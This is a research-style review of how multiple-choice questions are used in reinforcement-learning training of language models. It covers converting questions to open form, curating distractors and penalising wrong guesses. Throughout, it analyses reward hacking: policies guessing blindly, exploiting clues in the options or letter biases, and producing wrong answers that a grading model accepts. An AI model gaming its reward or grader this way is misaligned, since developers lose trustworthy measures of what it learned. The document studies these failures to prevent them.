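A third explanation concerns the opposite error, choosing "none" too often. Raman and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none" in one question out of every *k*, where *k* is the number of options, and replaced a wrong option in the rest. They then hid the stem. Reasoning models chose "none" 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%, although it was correct only 25% of the time. The reasoning models often wrote that the exercise was a trick question, to which "none" is a common answer. This is a guess about the test writer,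 like a student's belief that "all of the above" is usually right.

The habit largely disappeared when models could see the stem. When DeepSeek R1 (70B) chose "none", it was right 85% of the time, and it chose "none" in 58% of the cases where it should have. When a listed option was correct, it chose "none" only 6% of the time. These figures imply that "none" was correct on about 38% of the questions. On a typical four-option test, where "none" would be correct on 25%, a model with the same behaviour would be right about 76% of the time when it chose "none". Even so, a model that treated "none" mainly as a trick answer would have chosen it wrongly much more often. Treating "none" as a trick therefore explains what reasoning models do when they have little other information. It can't explain forced guessing, because it pushes models towards "none".

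Poor evidence can have a similar effect. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the photographs and added "none" to the options, InternVL2.5-8B chose "none" 85% to 97% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so only 5% to 10% of the time. Choosing "none" was strictly an error, since one of the descriptions was still correct, but the researchers regard it as appropriate because a blurred photograph no longer supports a confident choice. InternVL2.5-8B appears to have used "none" to mean "I can't tell". Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to have interpreted the option the same way in the forest example, when it rejected "none" because it could identify the scene. A reward for choosing "none" would not distinguish "I can't tell" from "none of these is correct", so a developer who wants a policy to learn both needs to offer "I don't know" as a separate response.

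## The case for removing the options

A policy that never sees the options can't eliminate them, compare them or settle for the least bad one. Some developers therefore turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before training, or discard them. Liu, Li and colleagues add that people who ask an AI system questions rarely supply a list of possible answers.

Chandak and colleagues describe an open-ended question as having a set of correct answers, one of which the model must produce. A multiple-choice question gives the model one correct answer and several incorrect ones, so the model only has to tell them apart, which it can sometimes do without knowing the question. Their results also suggest that flawed options are hard to repair. Other researchers had filtered HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and models prompted with only the options did worse on the filtered version. But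 a classifier trained on the options scored 93% on the filtered version, compared with 87% on the original.

A large answer space also makes lucky guesses rare. Eight blind guesses include the correct answer about 90% of the time when there are four options, but only about 0.8% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and all values are equally likely. Real answers are less evenly spread, so a policy that favours small numbers will do somewhat better.

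Experiments with audio show that a model can gain substantially without the evidence it is supposed to use. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. GRPO raised Qwen2-Audio-7B's score on one audio test by 14.8 points. When the researchers replaced the recordings with silence, the trained model still beat the untrained one by 11.2 points. Part of the improvement came from learning the format, since replies that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. But across the models they tested, most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the options.

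### How developers exclude questions that are easy to guess

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers noticed that some difficult problems have easily guessed answers, so a model can earn the reward even when it "reaches the correct answer through an incorrect reasoning process". They therefore excluded all "multiple-choice, true/false, and proof-based questions". For general question-answering tasks, they had a model guess each answer without reasoning, and removed any question it got right within eight attempts as "too easy-to-hack".

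If each guess is right with probability *p*, a question survives this filter with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. A question the model guesses correctly 25% of the time has about a 10% chance of surviving. One it guesses correctly 5% of the time has about a 66% chance, but eight guesses at it during training would still include a correct one about a third of the time. The filter also removes questions whose answers the model remembers, which suits a developer who wants to train reasoning.

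ByteDance turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones "to eliminate the possibility of guessing", according to its report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The questions came from a collection of several hundred thousand competition-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the developers cut to 100,000. They also altered some mathematics problems so that the answer was a whole number. For a separate mathematics test, they avoided obvious answers, such as numbers that already appear in the question.

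Neither report measures how much these rules helped. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) directly compares training a model on two versions of the same mixture of questions, one with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions and the other with no options. The researchers discarded questions that made no sense without their options, and open-ended questions with answers longer than ten words.

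The model trained without options averaged 56.9% on seven tests, compared with 55.7% for the model trained with them. More than half of this difference came from two mathematics tests, one of which has only 40 questions. On the other five tests, which are mostly multiple-choice, the average gain was 0.8 points. Removing the options from training didn't harm the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but the benefit is small enough that a second pair of training runs might not reproduce it.

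Some developers still train models on questions with fixed options. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics, describes a reward that grades several kinds of multiple-choice question by option label and also covers true/false questions.

### How ReVeL rewrites a question

Excluding multiple-choice questions wastes data, but many become unanswerable if a developer simply deletes their options. Liu, Li and colleagues designed ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), a method they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. It rewrites each question and, wherever possible, puts it in a form that a program can mark.

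ReVeL first sorts the questions. A program picks out those with numeric answers, and a language model divides the rest into three groups. Keyword questions have a short answer with few variants, such as a name or a date. Open-answer questions need a factual phrase or sentence. The remaining questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", depend on their options, and ReVeL assigns them to per-option verification.

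A language model then rewrites each question using instructions for its group. For a numeric question, it moves the unit into the question so that the answer is a bare number. For a keyword question, it lists every acceptable variant of the answer, and a check rejects answers that are too broad or longer than three words. For an open-answer question, it keeps the context and rewrites only the final phrase. For per-option verification, it keeps the options but asks the policy to mark each one true or false. The table gives an example of each type.

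| Type | Original | After rewriting | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Find the efficiency and power of a refrigeration system; options such as "4.87, 30.8 kW" | The same problem, asking for two numbers separated by a comma, with the power in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Name the manufacturer of the vehicle in the picture; four companies and an option stating that the image does not show this | The same question without options | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
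| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four possible endings | "Goya created this work while holding what professional position?" | Working as the court painter to the king of Spain |
| Per-option verification | Predict what a car will do next from the view in front of it; five descriptions | Mark each of the five descriptions true or false | True, False, False, False, False |

A program marks the numeric, keyword and true/false answers, and a language model marks the open ones. In the four tests that Liu, Li and colleagues converted, a program could mark between 72% and 96% of the questions. The highest figure was for EMMA, a test of reasoning about images from which they used the physics and chemistry questions. But half of the converted EMMA questions are true/false, so the policy still sees their options. In the other three tests, between 13% and 20% of the questions are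 true/false.

### Guessing with true/false statements

Marking every option true or false seems to make guessing much harder. A policy that guesses separately on each of *k* statements gets the whole list right with probability 1/2^*k*, which is about 6% for four statements. But the original question had one correct option, so exactly one statement in the converted question is true. A policy that has learned this only has to choose among *k* possible lists, each with a single "true". Its chance of success is then

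$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{k}$$

A policy that marks one of four statements "true" at random has a 25% chance of being right, the same as in the original question. Eliminating wrong answers also still improves its odds. The policy can learn that only one statement is true without being told, because every rewarded list contains exactly one "true".

Models don't seem to assume at the start that exactly one statement is true. Liu, Li and colleagues gave seven models converted questions from a harder version of MMMU, the university-level test with images. In 63% to 86% of their wrong answers, the models marked more than one statement true. A policy could therefore raise its score considerably just by learning to mark one. A developer could prevent this by adding or replacing statements so that the number of true ones varies and is sometimes zero.

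### Training on converted questions

Liu, Li and colleagues converted about 20,000 multiple-choice training questions into open-ended ones, in one set of 5,000 and another of 15,000. They used GRPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, on these sets, apparently in separate runs. They report a gain of about six percentage points on open-ended questions, with no loss on multiple-choice ones.

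Training on the smaller set raised average accuracy on open-ended questions from 21.3% to 28.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 28.5% to 34.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the larger set raised it by about eight and four points, respectively. The lead over models trained on the original multiple-choice questions was larger, at eight to nine points with the smaller set, because training on those questions slightly lowered open-ended accuracy.

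Converting the training questions made little difference to scores on multiple-choice tests. The smaller model scored 40.7% after training on converted questions and 40.5% after training on the originals. The larger model scored 46.8% with converted questions and 47.8% with the originals, so conversion may have lowered its score by one percentage point.

The open-ended gain is harder to interpret, because Liu, Li and colleagues used ReVeL to write both the training and test questions. A policy that had practised giving comma-separated numbers and true/false lists would do better on the test even if it had learned nothing else. This seems to have mattered on EMMA, where the smaller model improved by 12.9 points, compared with four or five on each of the other tests. If the true/false questions in EMMA have four statements each, a policy could earn about 12.5 points on the whole test by marking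 one statement true at random. Without EMMA, the average gains are 4.6 points for the smaller model and 5.0 for the larger one. Conversion therefore probably helps, but a test whose questions never had options, such as SimpleQA, would give a better estimate of how much.

### What conversion loses

If a developer only deletes the options, more than half of the questions become unusable. The filter that Liu, Li and colleagues used passed 48.9% of their MMLU-Pro sample and 44.1% of the questions from MMMU. The rest referred to their options, were incomplete sentences, asked for an opinion, or had several correct answers, only one of which was among the options.

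The losses are uneven across subjects because the filter rejects questions that ask what is "best" or "most likely", which are common in medicine. For example, the question about the pregnant woman with burning on urination asks for the best treatment. The keyed answer is nitrofurantoin, but without the options cefalexin is also reasonable, and a marker with a single reference answer would reject it. A training set of only the questions that pass would contain more calculation and factual recall, and less weighing of alternatives.

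Rewriting keeps many of these questions usable but can change what they test. The original question about Goya allowed for exile in England or study in Rome, but the rewritten one rules out both by revealing that he held a professional position. One of ReVeL's instructions to the language model contains a similar case. The original question asks which statement about the shape of a charged molecule is true, and the answer is that its carbon and oxygen atoms lie in one plane. The rewritten question asks how those atoms are arranged, so the policy no longer has to work out which feature of the molecule matters. In the BMW example, rewriting also removes the option stating that the image doesn't show the answer. The policy can still say so in its own words, but it no longer has the option as a reminder.

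A developer can handle questions with several correct answers by accepting all of them. *A²Search* (2025) describes a way to find alternative answers to ambiguous questions and add them to the answer key. The reward is an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers the policy found with the share of its own answers that were right. If a question has two accepted answers and the policy gives only one of them, the score is 0.67. If it gives both along with a wrong one, the score is 0.8. A policy gains little by listing many guesses, because each wrong answer lowers the score. The method still relies on the key containing all the reasonable answers.

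### Marking answers in free text

Removing the options makes answers harder to mark by program. Comparing a free answer with the reference word for word is too strict. Akter and colleagues point out that it would reject "the sky is generally blue most times" when the reference is "Sky is blue". Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions without options, and accepted any response that contained the reference answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes checking longer responses for keywords taken from a reference answer. Looser rules like these accept more paraphrases but also more wrong answers.

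Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The model receives the question without the options and answers in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response and the reference mean the same thing. Matching is usually easier than judging correctness without a reference, but not always. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking the response for a loop is easier than comparing it with a reference network.

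The method was tested on difficult mathematics problems, where a program could check each free-text answer. Agreement with the program was measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly 400 times larger, scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice marking scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit for questions that the tested model had got wrong in free text. On science and general-knowledge questions, recent matching models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

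Liu, Li and colleagues compared ReVeL's mixture of rules and a language model with a language model alone on 600 responses. The mixture was right 98.5% of the time and the language model alone 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses. On MMMU, the language model alone did slightly better. The mixture accepted a wrong answer 0.3% of the time and the language model alone 2.0%, which matters more for training than the difference in overall accuracy. If a policy answers a question wrongly eight times and the marker's errors are independent, at least one wrong answer earns a reward about 15% of the time at an error rate of 2.0%, and about 2% of the time at 0.3%. Both are far below the 90% for blind guessing among four options.

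These error rates come from responses by models that had not trained against the marker. During training, the policy earns a reward for anything the marker accepts, so it can learn to produce wrong answers that the marker misses. ByteDance's developers saw this risk in their first marking model, which compared the response with the reference and returned yes or no without reasoning. That model also judged equivalent answers, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, inconsistently. They trained a second marking model to reason before deciding, which they say makes it harder to exploit. The second model was right on 99.3% of 456 difficult cases, compared with 82.7% for the first. They had chosen these cases because the first model handled them unreliably, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably much smaller. The second model also needs far more computation.

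A developer may not notice when a policy begins to exploit the marker. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), rewards can rise while a growing share of the rewarded answers is wrong, and the training records cannot show this because they contain only the marker's verdicts. The developer therefore needs an independent check, such as having people periodically mark a sample of answers. The two-response format in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* removes the need for a marking model that the policy could exploit, but it again allows the policy to earn rewards by blind guessing.

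Even a grader that never misjudged a final answer would not stop a policy from guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer encourages a policy to guess an answer and then check whether it fits. Guessing sometimes earns a reward, whereas giving up never does, and the reward is the same whether the policy derived the answer or found it by trial and error.

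Guo and colleagues object to conversion for a different reason. Rejecting well-designed distractors gives a policy practice in telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and deleting the options removes that practice along with the clues.

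## The case for keeping the options and improving the wrong ones

A good distractor reflects a mistake that people really make. For the pregnant woman with burning on urination, an examiner might offer ciprofloxacin, which treats urinary infections but which doctors usually avoid in pregnancy. A candidate who recognised the infection but forgot the pregnancy might choose it. Guo and colleagues argue that developers who delete the options discard this information. An open-ended question penalises only the mistakes a policy happens to make, whereas a list of options can present a tempting mistake at every attempt. They therefore keep the stem and the correct answer and change only the distractors.

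### Sound and spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues divide the reasoning *c* that can lead to a choice *a* into a correct set *C*₊ and an incorrect set *C*₋. If *o*\* is the correct option, the probability of a reward is

$$\Pr[a=o^*] = \Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_+]\,\Pr[c\in C_+] + \Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_-]\,\Pr[c\in C_-]$$

The first product is the sound part of the reward and the second is the spurious part. Suppose a policy reasons correctly on 40% of its attempts. It picks the right option 95% of the time when its reasoning is correct and 35% of the time when its reasoning is flawed. The sound part is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, and the spurious part is 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21. The policy earns a reward on 59% of attempts, and more than a third of those rewards are spurious.

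A developer can shrink the spurious part by making flawed reasoning less likely to end at the right option. Guo and colleagues model that probability as

$$\Pr[a=o^*\mid c\in C_-] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of options, and λ is the share of cases in which the policy guesses blindly and is right one time in *n*. In the remaining cases, its flawed reasoning leads it to prefer some options over others, and *s* is the probability that it prefers the right one. *s* is high when the distractors are absurd, because even a confused policy avoids them, and low when a distractor matches the policy's misconception.

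The table shows the result when λ is 0.5, with *s* at 0.6 for weak distractors and 0.2 for strong ones. These values are illustrative, since Guo and colleagues did not estimate λ or *s*.

| Options | Contribution of blind guessing (λ/*n*) | Total, weak distractors | Total, strong distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 35% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 35% | 15% |

In this example, flawed reasoning is equally likely to pick the right answer from two options with a strong distractor and from ten options with weak ones. Adding options reduces only the guessing term, unless the new options are tempting enough to lower *s*. Even with a 15% chance of success per attempt, a policy that reasons badly in all eight attempts at a question will earn at least one reward 73% of the time.

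### Training with two to ten options

To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, two small models from 2024, on 8,004 of the questions, with a separate run for each number of options. They tested every trained model on all five versions of the remaining 1,413 questions. The table gives the accuracy on the two-option and ten-option versions.

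| Options in training | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen2, 2-option test | Qwen2, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Llama did best on each of the five tests when it had trained with the same number of options as the test. Qwen2 did so on three tests and came close on the other two. Guo and colleagues conclude that training with too many options usually does less harm than training with too few, though they say this depends on the model. Llama lost 6.2 points on the ten-option test after two-option training and 3.3 points on the two-option test after ten-option training. Qwen2 showed the opposite pattern, losing 3.4 and 8.9 points respectively.

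The mismatch also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on two options raised its score on the ten-option test by 0.3 points, while training on ten options raised it by 5.3.

Part of the loss seems to come from a learned preference for certain letters. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J, models trained on two options still chose A and B too often, while models trained on ten options spread their choices almost evenly. A policy rewarded only for choosing A or B may still favor those letters on a ten-option question that it could otherwise answer correctly.

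A developer who knows how many options the policy will face can add or remove distractors to match. Guo and colleagues cut questions to two options and had each policy write eight new distractors. Qwen2's score on the ten-option test rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, slightly above its score after training on the original ten. Llama's rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still 2.5 points below its score after training on the original ten. Distractors written by much stronger models worked about equally well, so the policies were probably not gaining knowledge from the model that wrote them.

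Although Guo and colleagues call the original ten options human-written, the developers of MMLU-Pro used GPT-4-Turbo to expand the lists from four options to ten, as Chandak and colleagues point out. The comparison is therefore largely between distractors from different language models, and it provides little evidence about the value of distractors written by experts.

If the developer doesn't know the number of options in advance, a mixture of different numbers is a reasonable default. With equal shares of questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options, Llama averaged 66.0% over the five tests, compared with 66.1% for the best single number of options. Qwen2 averaged 58.8% with the mixture and 59.2% with the best single number.

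### Weak, random and strong distractors

Guo and colleagues measure how tempting a distractor is by having a model answer the question eight times and looking at its mistakes:

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{times the model chose distractor } j}{\text{times the model chose any distractor}}$$

If the model makes five mistakes, choosing B four times and C once, B has a strength of 0.8 and C a strength of 0.2. If it makes none, every distractor has a strength of zero. The measure is relative to the number of mistakes, so if the model answers correctly seven times out of eight and chooses a distractor once, that distractor has the maximum strength of 1.

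They then cut each question to two options, the correct answer and one distractor chosen either at random or by strength. The table shows accuracy on the ten-option test after training.

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the policy itself | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest for the policy itself | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Strongest for the other small model | 52.25% | 46.94% |
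| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |

Weak distractors clearly did harm, lowering scores by 3.1 points for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen2 relative to random ones. It is much less certain that strong distractors are better than random ones. The gains were 0.78 and 0.32 points, or 11 and about five questions on a test of 1,413, and a second training run could easily reverse them. For the same reason, the evidence that distractors work best when they target the policy itself is only suggestive, although both models scored highest with those distractors.

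Guo and colleagues also claim that strong distractors make training effective even with two options. Their comparison omits the untrained models' scores on this test, so it can't show how much either policy learned. Both policies scored higher after ordinary ten-option training (58.61% and 50.07%), though some of that difference will come from the habit of choosing A and B.

Weak distractors may do harm both by letting flawed reasoning reach the right answer, as the formula predicts, and by making questions too easy to learn from. With weak distractors, the share of questions that the policies answered correctly in every attempt rose quickly, and a policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from those questions. Responses also became shorter. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because weakening a distractor increases both.

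### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues use the strength measure to rewrite a whole training set, in a procedure called Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC). The policy first answers each question several times, giving only a letter, and IDC drops any distractor that the policy never chose. In the filling phase, a second language model writes replacements, and IDC keeps those that the policy chooses at least once. Once the list is full, the replacement phase begins, in which the second model writes a challenger to the weakest distractor and IDC swaps it in only if it is stronger. After seven rounds, IDC selects the version of the question with the most distractors that the policy chose. If versions tie, it selects the one that the policy answered correctly least often.

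One of their examples concerns a 58-year-old man who has had a heart attack. Five days after treatment he is dizzy, his blood pressure is low, and a catheter detects extra oxygen in the artery leading to his lungs. The question asks what a doctor would expect to find. The answer is a harsh, loud murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone, lasting throughout the contraction of the heart. (The wall between the two lower chambers has torn, and oxygen-rich blood is leaking through.)

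The policy initially chose this answer every time, so IDC dropped all three distractors. The second model wrote three new murmurs, and the policy sometimes chose two of them: a soft, blowing murmur while the heart relaxes, and a high-pitched one at the upper right of the breastbone. It never chose the third, a continuous, machinery-like murmur, and a low-pitched rumble took its place in the next successful round. The replacement phase then swapped the first two murmurs for a mid-beat click followed by a late murmur, and a soft, blowing murmur while the heart contracts.

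The rejected machinery murmur is typical of an open channel between the aorta and the artery to the lungs, which would also explain the extra oxygen. An examiner might have kept it to test whether candidates could tell the two leaks apart, but this policy did not choose it. The second model seems to have misunderstood the case, since its notes attribute the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve. It could still write effective distractors, because IDC judges them only by whether the policy chooses them. The published example prints the same four options for the original question and the finished one, evidently by mistake, so a reader can't compare the examiners' distractors with their replacements.

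IDC is therefore hard to reconcile with the argument that experts' distractors are too valuable to delete. It discards those that don't confuse the policy, because it assumes that options that confuse the policy make better training material than options that confuse medical students. That assumption is reasonable, but it supports keeping the format more than keeping the experts' options. Raman and colleagues also found that a distractor that misleads a model doesn't necessarily reveal the model's actual mistake.

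### Results of training with curated options

Guo and colleagues applied IDC to MedQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and compared IDC with ordinary multiple-choice training and three ways of converting the questions. The table shows average accuracy over five medical tests.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
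| Options deleted from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions removed | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Questions rewritten by a model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Options curated with IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The headline gains of 3.23 points for Qwen2 and 3.27 for Llama are measured against the untrained models. Ordinary multiple-choice RLVR is a fairer baseline because the method changes only the distractors, and the gains over it are 1.73 points for Qwen2 and 2.45 for Llama. Against the best conversion method, they are 1.73 and 0.99 points.

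Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment three times and report average scores of 42.55% and 51.83% for IDC, with little variation between runs. But the scores they label as ordinary RLVR in these runs, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main experiment. If those scores are mislabelled, the repeated runs confirm only that IDC beats no training, and only the main experiment shows it beating ordinary RLVR.

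Four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which favours a model trained to choose among options. The fifth, PubMedQA, requires a short answer about a piece of biomedical research, but the answer is always yes, no or maybe, so even this test is closer to a three-option question than to an open one. On PubMedQA, Llama scored 77.6% after IDC, 78.8% after training on rewritten questions and 78.0% with no training, while Qwen2 still did best with IDC.

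IDC also beat the original options on Qwen2.5-14B, by between 0.8 and 1.4 points depending on which model wrote the distractors. On law questions it led by 2.7 points, but the test had only about 100 questions. The policies could also write their own distractors. Llama averaged 52.49% this way, slightly more than with distractors from the larger model that Guo and colleagues used by default. Curation took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

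To check whether IDC reduces spurious rewards, Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge the reasoning in 200 sampled pairs of responses, and people verified its judgements. The proportion of responses that earned a reward through flawed reasoning fell from 0.260 with the original options to 0.110 with IDC, a drop too large to be sampling error. However, IDC also makes questions harder, so the policy earns fewer rewards of every kind. If it had earned a reward on 60% of attempts before curation and 25% after, the spurious share of its rewards would have stayed at about 43%. The published figures don't include the overall reward rate for this sample.

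Increasing the number of options from two to ten reduced the rate of spurious rewards by almost the same amount, from 0.241 to 0.095 in a sample of 400 pairs. Yet Qwen2 scored much lower on two-option questions after training with ten options than after training with two. A lower rate of spurious rewards therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score on every test, and the 15-point drop under IDC doesn't by itself measure how much the policy improves.

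### When a new distractor is also correct

A language model asked to write a tempting wrong answer will sometimes write a correct one. Guo and colleagues therefore have a model compare each new distractor with the correct answer and reject it if the two mean the same. Over seven rounds, this check rejected 652 distractors on 222 of 5,000 questions (4.44%). Most were alternative medical names, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1 and "temporal arteritis" for giant cell arteritis.

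The 4.44% covers only the errors that the check caught. The check's instructions are to reject a distractor only if its meaning is completely identical to that of the correct answer, so a different answer that is also correct would pass. For example, cefalexin would pass as a distractor when the keyed answer is nitrofurantoin. A policy that chooses cefalexin will then get no reward, and training will make its sound reasoning less likely.

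IDC's selection makes this worse, because the policy is likely to choose a distractor that is actually correct. Suppose that 2% of the distractors that pass the check are also correct, and that the policy chooses these often enough for 90% to survive, compared with 30% of the wrong ones. Correct answers would then make up about 6% of the surviving distractors, three times their original share. A developer could reduce the problem by asking a stronger model or an expert whether each surviving distractor could be defended as an answer, which is a broader question than whether it matches the key.

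A separate problem is that the policy can earn rewards by learning which letter to pick instead of learning the answer. This can happen if the key favours certain letters or the policy sees a question many times. IDC doesn't prevent it, because it requires new distractors to take the letters of the old ones, which leaves the correct answer where the examiners put it. Shuffling the options each time a question appears does prevent it and takes little effort, although options such as "both A and C" need rewriting first.

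Shuffling the options doesn't stop a policy from memorising the words of the answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a test for memorisation in which the options are all identical or all blank, so only a model that remembers the letter can beat chance. The test would miss a model trained on the same questions with shuffled options. Shuffling also doesn't stop a model trained on two-option questions from favouring A and B, since those are the only letters used in training. A developer could try labelling the two options with letters drawn at random from A to J.

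### Do harder options stop exploitation?

Raman and colleagues argue that harder distractors are not enough. They compared MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, with MMLU-Pro, whose developers removed questions that most models found easy and expanded the lists to ten options. With the stem hidden, they rescaled each model's accuracy *A* so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, whatever the number of options *k*:

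$$\frac{kA-1}{k-1}$$

On this scale, 40% with four options and 28% with ten are equivalent, since both give 0.2.

MMLU-Pro's options were harder to exploit than MMLU's for nearly all the ordinary models, but those models could still score roughly 0.05 to 0.10 by exploiting them. The two Mistral models were exceptions and exploited MMLU-Pro more than MMLU. MMLU-Pro was also often harder for reasoning models to exploit, but better reasoning made up much of the difference, and they exploited it more easily than ordinary models exploited MMLU.

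The classifiers that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone give a less favourable result, scoring 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.19 and 0.34 on the same scale. MMLU-Pro therefore seems harder for most models to exploit without training on the clues, but easier for a model that has trained on them, which is closer to what happens in reward training. The two benchmarks also contain different questions, so the options may not explain the whole difference.

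Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models are to blame. Their classifier scored 61% on a version of MMLU for which a language model had written both the questions and the options. *LvBench* (2023), which describes a set of questions about long videos, reports that ChatGPT's distractors were longer than the correct answers and resembled one another in wording, so its developers turned to human writers. Newer models may write less distinctively, but *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different language models resemble one another and generally differ from those that people write. If a language model writes all the distractors and an examiner writes the answer, a policy may learn to pick the option that is written differently from the rest.

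These results don't transfer directly to IDC. MMLU-Pro gives every model the same distractors, whether or not that model is likely to choose them, whereas IDC preferentially uses distractors that the policy has just chosen when shown the question. The policy therefore can't be dismissing them at a glance, at least at the start of training. The mathematics and programming questions that Raman and colleagues used are a closer comparison, because their distractors came mostly from wrong answers that 60 open models had given. When models scored below chance without seeing the question, it was usually on tests of this kind. Wrong answers taken from real model errors can evidently draw a model away from the right answer, though a policy in training could learn to use that pattern too.

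IDC curates the options only once, before training, so a distractor that fools the policy early on may be easy to recognise a thousand questions later. Its prompt specifies distractors that match the correct answer in form and style, which should help. Results on tests whose options IDC did not write also ease this concern. On MedXpertQA, a difficult medical exam, Llama scored 19.3% after IDC and 16.3% after ordinary training. Learning to recognise one model's writing would not have produced that gain, but a general skill at comparing plausible options would carry over.

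A clue in the options also matters only if the policy uses it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect reliance on such clues. They found that twelve models did not depend on the clues when the question was also shown. But those models had finished training, and training on a multiple-choice reward could teach a policy to start using any clue that raises its reward.

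The best way to settle the disagreement would be to train one policy on the original options and another on curated ones, and test both at intervals with the stem hidden. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Raman and colleagues ran this experiment. If the score of the policy trained on curated options rose faster, the developer could have the model that writes the distractors also paraphrase the correct answer, so that all the options share a style. Curation also takes little enough compute to repeat during training, which would keep the distractors aimed at the policy's current mistakes. Every list would still contain the keyed answer, though, so the policy would get no practice in rejecting a list that has no right answer.

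## The case for rewarding a refusal to choose

Under the usual multiple-choice reward, a policy gets 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", while a guess sometimes gets 1. Training therefore discourages abstention (declining to choose or answer), even when the policy can only guess or every option is wrong. A developer can change this without altering the questions by deducting points for wrong answers and leaving the score for abstention at 0.

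### When answering pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. A policy with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points from answering. Answering therefore pays when

$$p > \lambda(1-p), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For a blind guess among *k* options, *p* is 1/*k*, so the guess breaks even at a penalty of

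$$\lambda = \frac{1/k}{1-1/k} = \frac{1}{k-1}$$

Formula scoring deducts enough for each wrong answer to cancel, on average, the points that candidates gain by guessing. The SAT, the American college admission test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on questions with five options. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest gets, on average, 55% right and 45% wrong. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer reduces its score to 40%, the share it knows.

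Formula scoring doesn't deter a candidate who can eliminate options. A policy that rules out two of the four has an even chance of being right, so with a penalty of 1/3 it still gains a third of a point per guess on average. The penalty has to rise to 1 before that guess is worthless. More generally, a developer who wants the policy to answer only when its confidence exceeds *t* should set

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

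| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Guess that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | Blind guess among ten options |
| 1/3 | 25% | Blind guess among four options |
| 1 | 50% | Guess between the last two options |
| 3 | 75% | Answer that is right three times in four |
| 9 | 90% | Answer that is right nine times in ten |

This is an instance of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. Under Chow's rule, a machine declines to classify an input when its chance of error exceeds a threshold set by the penalties for errors and abstentions. Here, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ, so the machine should abstain when its chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + λ), the same threshold as above.

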